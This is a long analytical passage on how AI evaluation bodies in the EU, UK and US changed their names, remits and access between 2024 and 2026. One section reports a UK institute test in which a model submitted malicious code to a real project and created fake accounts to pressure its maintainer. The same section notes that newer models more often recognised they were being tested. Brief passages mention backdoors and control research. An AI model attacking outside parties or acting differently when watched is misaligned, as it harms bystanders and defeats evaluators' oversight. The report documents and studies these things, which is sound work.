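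These were all requests for information, and the companies under investigation supply the answers. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the Act's toughest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The Office is considering doing this through what it calls embedded evaluation. Independent evaluators would work inside a company for an extended period, with access to internal models, staff and documents much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on who should qualify as an evaluator, what evaluators should see and what they could publish. The Office can fine companies, but it still has to settle the questions about access that British and American evaluators negotiate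 with each company.

The EU is also under pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI developers are American, so any large fine under the AI Act could become a trade dispute. The Commission could avoid such a dispute without amending the Act, because the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate models but does not require it to.

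### The international network loses "safety" from its name

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, ten governments and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety and to build a network of their institutes. The network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul agreement, and Germany and Italy, which had, did not join as separate members. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described its members as technical organizations that aimed to "advance AI safety".

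The network has no power over its members or over AI companies. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, which Japan has led. These tests can show whether two institutes get the same result from the same model, and whether a safeguard that works in English also works in other languages. The members' different powers make it harder to share information about unreleased models. A company might let a research institute see a model but object if the results reached the EU AI Office, which could use them to start an investigation. Araujo and colleagues had suggested different levels of membership, with the fullest access for members that accepted limits on how they used the information.

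The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK institute announced the change on 8 December, and the British government published its press release the next day. The most obvious change was the removal of the word "safety", which MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

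The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It argues that better measurement builds public trust, which encourages people to adopt AI and so creates jobs. These reasons are vague and don't explain why the network dropped "safety". The most likely explanation is that the British and American members had already dropped the word from their own names that year, and that governments with different views on AI risk could all support measurement. The US government in particular might have found it awkward to remain in a network of "safety institutes" after renaming its own.

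The new name describes what the members had mostly been doing already, so the change may have had very little effect on the technical work. All ten members stayed, and the network later met in Seoul and produced a guide to good practice in evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. But the new name commits the members only to a method, and no longer to a purpose. A member that measures how well a model translates legal documents fits the new name as well as one that tests whether a model can help make a weapon.

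### Were these mandates steadier?

A statute did slow change in the EU. Amending the AI Act took about eight months and required a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the national governments, whereas the network changed its name at a single meeting. The EU's process was also public, so companies and campaigners could see what the Commission wanted to remove and argue about it.

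The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models have survived a modest political test. Voters elected a new European Parliament in June 2024, three months after the old one approved the AI Act. The new Parliament delayed other parts of the Act in the name of simplification but kept these powers. Timing may have mattered as much as the law. The Omnibus went through Parliament while officials were worried about the hacking abilities of Mythos, and no company had yet been fined under these powers. Political support may have protected the Office more than the statute did, as with the American agencies that Lewis studied.

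Companies also had regulatory duties to assess risks and report incidents, so the Office could enforce these as soon as its powers began, without having to persuade each developer to take part. But enforcement gives those developers and the American government a reason to want a weaker Office. Companies had less reason to oppose the first-wave bodies, which had less power over them.

Japan's experience suggests that a modest role can be steady too. The institute outlasted Kishida, the prime minister who ordered it, kept "safety" in its name when other institutes dropped it, and was due to double in size. It had no dramatic findings to defend, and many ministries had an interest in its guides. But Kishida's party chose his successors, so the institute has not faced a government led by its founders' opponents. Its role may also have been steady because the institute mattered little to potential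 opponents, which could change as it starts to evaluate models itself.

The records are too short to rank these designs. By December 2026, the EU Office had held its enforcement powers for four months and had not publicly fined a developer or forced one to submit a model for evaluation. The 2027 budget will be an early test, because the EU could leave the Office's powers intact and still refuse to fund the 38 extra staff who would use them.

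## The United Kingdom from 2024 to 2026: a narrower name and a growing institute

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Peter Kyle became technology secretary. He could have closed the eight-month-old UK institute with an announcement, but he planned to make it more permanent. Soon after taking office, he told executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and other companies to expect an AI bill covering large language models, according to eWeek. The bill would also turn the institute into an "arm's length government body", which ministers fund and oversee but do not run day to day.

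By December 2026 the government had still not introduced the bill. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched a plan to attract AI businesses to Britain, which eWeek interpreted as a shift toward the technology companies. A year later a speaker in the House of Lords complained that ministers had "stalled" on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

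Seven months after the election, Kyle renamed the institute and changed the subjects it covered. He could do this on his own authority because no statute set the institute's remit. If one had, he might have had to defend the change in Parliament first.

### The renaming of February 2025

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the AI Security Institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

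Kyle also gave the institute more to do, including setting up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether "open or closed". Evaluators can download and test an open model without asking its developer, but by then the public can download it too. Kyle said the Defence Ministry's science laboratory, a new Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre would help with this work.

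In the letter, Kyle wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which he said his department was handling elsewhere. In his written statement to Parliament the same day, "AI Security Institute", he said the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. That wording left the team slightly more room to study these subjects than the letter did.

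The government was inconsistent about whether anything had changed. The official announcement, which the defense trade body ADS republished as *UK AI Security Institute established*, described a "revitalised" institute. Kyle spoke of a "renewed focus" but said the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His written statement said the new name better matched priorities the team had "always focussed on". A department spokesperson went further in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, saying that bias and free speech had "never been priorities".

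This was wrong about the place of bias in the written remit, since both the founding paper and Rishi Sunak had included it. It described the institute's actual work much more accurately, because the early partnerships and access agreements had favored extreme risks.

Kyle's disavowal of free speech work is stranger, because the founding paper had given the institute no such work beyond studying persuasion and disinformation. He may have had an American audience in mind. Earlier that week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and in his written statement he praised American companies for taking security seriously.

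### What the institute dropped, kept and added

Kyle used "security" much more broadly than the founding paper had, to mean almost anything dangerous enough to concern the state. He even included risks "from the models themselves", citing the *International AI Safety Report* led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. So the new name suggested a bigger change of subject than Kyle ordered in the letter.

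| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Listed under societal impacts | Excluded as a focus |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Listed | Continued, with large experiments |
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Continued, with closer ties to security agencies |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not singled out | Added, with a dedicated team |
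| Loss of control | Listed | Continued, and prominent by 2026 |
| Alignment | Part of basic safety research | Expanded, with its own grant program |

Some work on societal effects continued after the renaming. The institute's May 2025 research agenda still included human influence and society's resilience to AI, alongside cyberattacks, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Its researchers later published a large study in the journal Science on how conversational AI persuades people. The AI Security Institute's home page still describes its purpose as understanding the "capabilities and impacts" of advanced AI. Research on persuasion was probably easier to keep than research on discrimination because it has an obvious link to national security, since a hostile state could use AI to persuade people.

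The institute's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, grew after the renaming. In October 2024, before the change, the institute had invited grant proposals on "systemic" safety, which concerns how well society and its infrastructure cope with AI. In July 2025 it and several partners launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that started with about £15 million. Although the institute no longer had "safety" in its name, Kanishka Narayan, later the minister for AI, told Parliament in March 2026 that part of its role was advancing "the scientific field of AI safety". In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) listed helping developers to strengthen "security and alignment" before release among the reasons the institute exists.

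### A misbehaving model as a research subject

An accident in the institute's own tests provided the clearest evidence of its current scope. In July 2026 its evaluators gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cyber task with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

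In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), for which researchers replayed variations of the scenario. In one version they told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the same model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become better behaved or better at recognizing a test.

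A body that dealt only with criminals and hostile states would have had little reason to run these experiments, because nobody had asked the model to attack a stranger. The researchers wanted to know why a model does something it can describe as wrong. This question belongs to alignment and loss of control, and would have counted as safety research under the founding paper.

The accident also weakened the institute's claim to be a careful tester. Narayan told Parliament that standard security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented it, along with similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute stopped the activity, investigated and published its findings. It then began restricting internet access in its tests, monitoring them in real time and strengthening the sealed environments where models run. Publishing an embarrassing result is a good sign in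 a testing body, but outsiders had to rely on the institute's own account of what went wrong.

### Where the work on bias went

Kyle named two places where his department was dealing with bias. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded projects that combined technical and social methods to reduce discrimination by AI systems. It was a single competition that opened in October 2023 with about £400,000 to award and picked its winners in 2024. Because this small program had already committed its money, it could not take over a continuing job from the institute.

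His other example was AI assurance, the business of checking whether an AI system does what its maker claims. This work has grown. In September 2025 the government promised an £11 million innovation fund for the industry, and in October 2026 ministers promised details of support for AI "verification" within months, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But an assurance company tests for whatever its customer or a regulator requests, which may be discrimination in a hiring tool or security flaws in a chatbot. Neither the fund nor the October announcement was mainly about bias.

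The department also changed. By September 2026, Narayan worked for both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, whose name covered much of the work of Kyle's department. Keeping Kyle's promise to handle bias "elsewhere" in his department was now up to other ministers.

There was a reasonable case for moving bias away from the institute. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should face regulation "at the point of use". This approach suits discrimination quite well, because regulators already oversee the employers, banks and police forces that use AI. But those regulators cannot easily examine a model before its release, and each sees only its own part of the economy.

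Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the arrangement was not working well. It described a "patchy and confused" set of laws and many regulators, with no single body to coordinate them. Its examples include prisoner-profiling systems that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee expected some victims to get no redress because of gaps in this system. It also credited the government with important steps against some risks, especially to national security, so its view of the government's priorities was close to Kyle's.

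### The dispute over who lost protection

Critics reacted to the renaming within days. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the explicit removal of bias from the government institute's remit. He said the government had earlier promised to tackle a range of harms through its institute, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such harms could turn the public against AI.

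Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, argued that the government should not treat security and transparency as competing priorities, because they support each other. He said that if ministers avoided questions about training data, the largest internet platforms would answer them in private.

Kyle told Onwurah, without giving evidence, that the new name matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". People may well expect a government body to worry about bioweapons first, but that does not show that they wanted it to leave out discrimination. His department's spokesperson argued more convincingly that a clear mandate helps a small team concentrate on the most serious risks.

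Dudfield's point about training data had little to do with the institute, which had never had a say in what data companies used. Birtwistle's question about a plan proved more relevant. Nineteen months later, the human rights committee was still looking for someone to coordinate AI regulation, and the program Kyle had cited had ended.

The public probably lost less testing than the critics feared, because the institute had done little on bias, but it did lose a commitment. While the founding paper applied, an MP could ask the institute for its findings on discrimination and expect it to provide them or explain why it had none. After February 2025, the institute could answer that discrimination was outside its remit.

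### What supported the institute without a statute

The institute's closeness to government partly made up for the missing legislation. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the British and American bodies and found that the British one had far more influence over its own government. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Adam Beaumont, appointed interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. The institute also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, so its findings could reach the people who defend government networks.

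The institute's usefulness to developers gave it a second source of support. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had credited it with finding flaws in their new models, and it had signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Westminster Brief records that in May 2026 a minister told MPs the institute was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies. A company that gets a free and expert security review has a reason to return with its next model, but less reason to accept advice to delay a release.

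Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation tools. They also credit the institute with attracting first-rate technical staff despite paying less than industry. These staff could easily find other jobs, so closing the institute would save some money but break up a team that a later government would struggle to rebuild.

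Personal ties can disappear when people change jobs. Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). After that, no one person both ran the institute's technical work and advised the prime minister full time. By then Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was director. By November he shared the leadership with Nate Burnikell, and the two signed the institute's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

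Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer in July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) and became the third prime minister the institute had served. Under him it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, although at the end of November its website still listed it under Kyle's old department. Burnham told MPs that the institute was a "global asset" and credited Sunak, a Conservative, with creating it. Such cross-party support matters a good deal because any prime minister could close the institute.

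### The break in access in 2026

The institute's most serious problem came from outside Britain. According to MLex, the Commons science committee warned in July 2026 that new American restrictions on advanced models showed that even an ally could cut Britain off from critical technology. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

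The Trump administration had asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, which probably explains Anthropic's refusal. By 11 October the administration had withdrawn the request, according to a Telegraph story summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the American government.

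For at least some weeks, a foreign government had stopped part of the institute's main work, although the institute's remit, budget and staff stayed the same. The British politicians who controlled its mandate had not made this decision. The interruption was short, and the recovery suggests that both the companies and Washington saw some value in British testing, but Washington could make the same request for the next model.

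Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should respond by proving its worth beyond its relationships with the leading laboratories. One way to do this is to test open models, which no developer or government can withhold after release. The institute already compares them with closed models, and it reports on its home page that recent open models matched the cyber skills of frontier models released four to seven months earlier. But testing open models would not let the institute warn ministers about the newest systems before the public gets them.

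### Is the institute's resilience "strained"?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which appeared in April 2026, before the break in access, rates six systems of AI governance as "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing" on each of six qualities drawn from political theory. The institute gets "adequate" for accountability, because it publishes reports and tools and answers to a parliamentary committee, but "failing" for what the paper calls corrigibility, because it cannot make a company change a model or stop a release.

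The paper defines a resilient arrangement as one that has backups, copes with stress without collapsing and does not depend on any one part. It rates the institute's resilience "strained" because the institute has no statute, was renamed for political reasons and would not be replaced by anything if it failed.

The renaming is weak evidence of strain. It shows that ministers can redirect the institute easily, but resilience concerns what happens under pressure, and afterward the institute kept most of its subjects, added others and grew. It may be coping rather well. The paper is also harder on the institute than on the EU's AI Act. It credits the Act for backups on paper and rates its resilience "adequate", while conceding that most of the Act's supervisory bodies were not yet working. It gives the institute little credit for having outlasted a change of governing party.

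The paper also does not show that a statute would solve the problem. Money and staff can evidently matter as much as legal status. The US Food and Drug Administration has strong statutory powers, but the paper gives its oversight of AI medical devices the same "strained" rating, partly because the agency had lost about 15 percent of its workforce.

The argument about depending on one part is much stronger, and the events of 2026 supported it. Almost all of the institute's pre-deployment work needed permission from a few American companies, and the US government could interrupt it with a request. The paper had also warned that nobody was obliged to tell Parliament when a developer refused access. In September the public learned of a refusal from a newspaper, so the "adequate" rating for accountability seems too high.

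One author designed and applied the ratings, and the paper acknowledges that another analyst could disagree, especially about whether a rating should be "adequate" or "strained". "Strained" still seems about right for the institute's resilience, but more because of its access to models than because of its name. A British statute would have made it harder for Kyle to drop bias from the institute's work, but it could not have stopped the US government from asking Anthropic to keep a model in the United States.

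### Parliament and the legal position in December 2026

MPs took much more interest in the institute in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face. In a letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, Sunak's former summit representative, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". Her complaint was about ARIA, but it related to an old worry about the small group of people who move between British AI policy and AI companies.

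The institute was also slow to answer the business committee. Liam Byrne, its Labour chair, had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date during a parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work" with Parliament. The institute appeared before the committee on 13 October, the same day as former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four large developers, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

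The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report calls the institute's work "invaluable" but identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Several concern things the institute cannot do or demand: seeing a model before release, verifying a company's safety claims, learning of every serious incident or halting a deployment. The MPs noted that voluntary cooperation offers no guarantee when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

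Burnham gave the institute more work twelve days later. He published a letter in which the institute had warned him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. De Zoete and Burnikell believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed that they were "highly uncertain". Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Although its name referred to security, the institute was now the prime minister's main source on loss of control.

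As in 2023, the government broadened the institute's remit by announcement. According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute would draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, offer its expertise to other countries, and help developers by independently evaluating their models. It was already working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. Burnham also wanted independent experts to be able to check whether developers were managing their risks, perhaps by working inside the laboratories, but he proposed to achieve this through an international agreement.

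The government had been unable to agree on legislation. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that ministers were struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Narayan (2026) had told Byrne in September that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration, and in October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". That month, Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute was on a "delicate path" between maintaining its contacts with developers and responding to louder calls for regulation.

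On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He argued that most developers were American or Chinese and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports the same warning in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The recent break in access gave the warning some credibility. But the EU had already given its AI Office the power to demand access, and most leading American developers had signed the EU's code of practice. Europe is a much larger market than Britain, though, so companies would find it harder to leave.

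Reynolds's objection applies to duties on developers, not to a shorter law that would establish the institute, set the subjects it covers, protect its right to publish and require it to tell Parliament when a company refuses access. Such a law would impose no duties on American companies, and it would be close to what Kyle offered in 2024. As of early December 2026 the government has not introduced one, and the institute remains a unit within a department, with no power to compel access.

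## The United States in 2025: from safety institute to standards center

After President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the US center went more than four months without a clear purpose. It still had its staff, its place inside NIST and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump's AI order, signed three days later, called for a national plan by July. Meanwhile, nobody outside the administration could tell whether the plan would include a safety institute.

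### The director leaves and the layoffs begin

Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, left on 5 February, about a year after her appointment (Insurance Journal, 2025). Two days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the center's technical staff would not attend the AI summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). Less than three months before the summit, the center had helped to launch the international network of institutes in San Francisco.

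The next threat was to the center's staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 February that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about one in seven of its roughly 3,400 employees (Fortune, 2025). The report described the center as "gutted". The cuts targeted probationary employees, recent recruits whom the government can dismiss more easily than others. Most of the center's staff were probationary because the center was only 15 months old.

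The actual cuts were much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, of whom 42 worked on semiconductor subsidies and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025), so the center's evaluators seem to have kept their jobs. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was dismissing probationary staff across the government, so the threat may have had little to do with AI safety. But dismissing new employees does the most damage to new organizations, whatever their mandate.

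NIST also changed what it asked of the center's outside research partners, narrowing the center's remit before Lutnick had published a new one. The partners' new agreement left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to a Wired report republished by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The agreement also dropped work on labeling synthetic content and tracing where content came from, which had been part of the center's job when Gina Raimondo announced it in 2023.

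### Who wanted to keep the center

Companies whose models the center tested were among its defenders. On 6 March Anthropic (2025) asked the White House to preserve the center and build on its agreements with developers. Anthropic had found that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was getting better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and had confirmed this in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. It had also found that R1, a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic thought developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, but that the government first needed the means to produce such evidence.

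A week later OpenAI (2025) suggested "reimagining" the center as a single "front door" to the federal government. Companies would cooperate voluntarily and in return get classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state laws on frontier model security. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described much the same bargain in an interview (Insurance Journal, 2025). For OpenAI, voluntary federal testing was partly a way to avoid compulsory state rules. It counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and acknowledged that only Congress could override state law.

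Eight trade and advocacy groups wrote to Lutnick on 10 March to warn that downsizing NIST would hurt American companies. In their letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), they credited Trump's first administration with starting the agency's work on AI and accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach", but did not name the AI Safety Institute. One of them, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had named the institute in a separate letter, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025). Another, the Center for Data Innovation, wanted the government to preserve the institute but refocus it on basic standards, TechTarget reported.

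Civil society groups also objected to the layoffs. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology defended the institute partly on grounds of competitiveness, telling Fortune (2025) that closing it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Most of these supporters pitched the administration a body that would serve security and industry, and said little about bias or privacy. This was probably good tactics, and the body Lutnick announced in June was close to the one they pitched.

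### The June 2025 remit, clause by clause

Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. The center would stay inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described its overall role and listed six tasks.

The three goals in the center's May 2024 vision document are too general for a detailed comparison. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 (White House, 2024) turned them into specific duties, so the table uses both documents.

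| June 2025 | 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's primary point of contact in government | The same role, in the memorandum | Kept, with a more commercial purpose |
| Guidelines and help with voluntary standards | Spreading good safety practice | Kept, with "security" in place of "safety" |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept |
| Unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | The same three risks, plus system autonomy | Kept, but autonomy dropped from the list |
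| No mention of rights or bias | Tests for privacy, discrimination and free expression, where appropriate | Dropped |
| Assessing rival countries' AI, its adoption and the state of competition | Not among the center's listed duties | New |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Not among the center's listed duties | New |
| Coordinating with defense, energy and intelligence agencies | The same, in more detail | Kept |
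| Resisting foreign regulation and seeking American dominance of standards | Supporting other AI safety organizations | New; support for others dropped |

Biden's 2024 memorandum had already made the center the government's "primary" point of contact with AI developers, so the 2025 clause on industry was not a new concession to business. The stated purpose of that contact did change, from testing "safety, security, and trustworthiness" in 2024 to testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems" in 2025.

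"Demonstrable" is the most important new word in the clause on testing. It could mean that evaluators should study risks they can measure, which any good laboratory would accept. But it could also mean that somebody must demonstrate a risk before the center tests for it. That would be circular, because evaluators demonstrate risks by testing for them. It would also favor familiar dangers, such as hacking, over the possibility of a model escaping human control. The clause introduces its three examples with "such as", so evaluators could still study model autonomy if their managers allowed it.

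Biden's memorandum had also given the center 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated, and required it to send the president at least one report a year on its findings and on whether developers' fixes worked. Lutnick's statement sets no targets or deadlines and doesn't specify that testing should happen before release. The center could still run such tests, but it would be harder to show that it had fallen short of its mandate.

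The clause on adversaries' systems covers "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a system behave differently, for example by writing insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. An American model could also behave covertly if someone tampered with its training data or if it learned to deceive its testers. Evaluators could look for this under the general clause on national security risks, but Lutnick explicitly asked them to look for it only in foreign systems.

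Several clauses in Lutnick's statement resemble OpenAI's March proposal. OpenAI wanted the government to compare American AI with its rivals' and to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". It also wanted American officials to represent American companies in standards bodies and encourage foreign regulators to be "pro-growth". Officials may not have copied OpenAI, since concern about Chinese models was widespread after DeepSeek released R1 in January. Lutnick's statement also did not include the protection from state laws that OpenAI had asked for.

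### What the AI Action Plan added

The administration published its national plan on 23 July 2025. The plan names the center in 16 recommendations, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Some repeat parts of the June remit, including testing American frontier models with their developers and assessing adversaries' systems. The plan extends the tests of American models to cover risks from radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, with help from agencies with expertise in those weapons.

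Most of the others were new, and many concerned security. The center was to:

- help collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- work with developers to protect their technology from hackers and disloyal employees
- contribute to technical standards for high-security data centers
- help the Department of Homeland Security set up a center for sharing information about threats to AI
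- help prepare teams that respond when AI systems fail or come under attack

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also gave the center a part in research that the June remit had left out. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, was to run a program with the center on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a particular output, and control research seeks ways to keep a system within limits even if it misbehaves. The plan's stated reason for the program is that the military needs predictable systems. Its introduction also promises to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", which is hard to reconcile with a narrow reading of "demonstrable". So seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, some AI safety topics had returned under other names.

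The center was to help publish guidance on how other federal agencies could test AI for their own purposes, and to hold meetings at least twice a year where officials and researchers could compare methods. This could make the center harder to close, because more of the government would depend on it for advice.

The plan could not fund these tasks, since only Congress can appropriate money. It recommended that the center and other agencies recruit leading AI researchers. But a body that had about a dozen staff in 2024 would need many more people to be a test laboratory, an intelligence partner and a standards adviser at the same time. Without them, each new task would take evaluators away from testing models.

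### Censorship, and tests of political content

In his June statement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", but he did not say which standards he meant. The center had never had the power to regulate anyone or order a company to remove speech. Biden's memorandum listed freedom of expression among the rights that the center's tests should protect.

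Conservatives worried instead that government work on misinformation and bias would encourage companies to suppress lawful opinions without being ordered to. In March, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, had asked NIST for messages between the center and its outside partners containing words such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias". The group was looking for evidence, so its request is not evidence that this happened. The worry was still reasonable, because companies often follow voluntary standards to stay on good terms with the government.

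The Action Plan then told the center to study whether Chinese frontier models reflected "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results where appropriate. To do this, evaluators have to write questions on subjects such as Taiwan or the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, decide which answers match the party's position, and count how often the model gives those answers or refuses to reply. A test for bias involves much the same steps, and the hard part of both is deciding what a fair answer would be.

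A good defense of the policy is that the administration objected to the American government influencing the output of Americans' software, not to the study of political content as such. Measuring a foreign state's censorship does not censor anybody, and a company choosing a Chinese model for customer service might well want to know which topics the model will not answer questions about. The Chinese government also has legal power over Chinese developers.

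Elsewhere, the plan weakens this defense by recommending that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep their systems "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". On the same day, Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which put this recommendation into practice, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Someone in government would therefore have to judge the politics of American models too. The plan did not assign this job to the center, but the center would be an obvious choice. Companies that wanted federal contracts would also have a reason to adjust their models' answers, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the rule on objectivity could deepen partisan divides.

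The center can lower the risk to its reputation by asking American models the same questions. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a Chinese model's answer reflects party control or just repeats claims that are common online. Even then, a later administration could cite this work as a precedent for its own political tests.

The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use, though CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Standards are much less useful to industry if they change with each president. In February 2026 ten trade associations, representing banks and carmakers as well as technology companies, asked Lutnick to preserve the framework's "core structure and functions", according to the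 Business Software Alliance. Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026) reported that lobbyists feared officials would cut parts they considered "woke" from guidelines on which companies had already spent time and money.

### A new name for the same work, or a new job?

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change on the day it was announced as a "continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the group's president, Brad Carson, praised the focus on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development* also described the new body's responsibilities as similar to the old one's.

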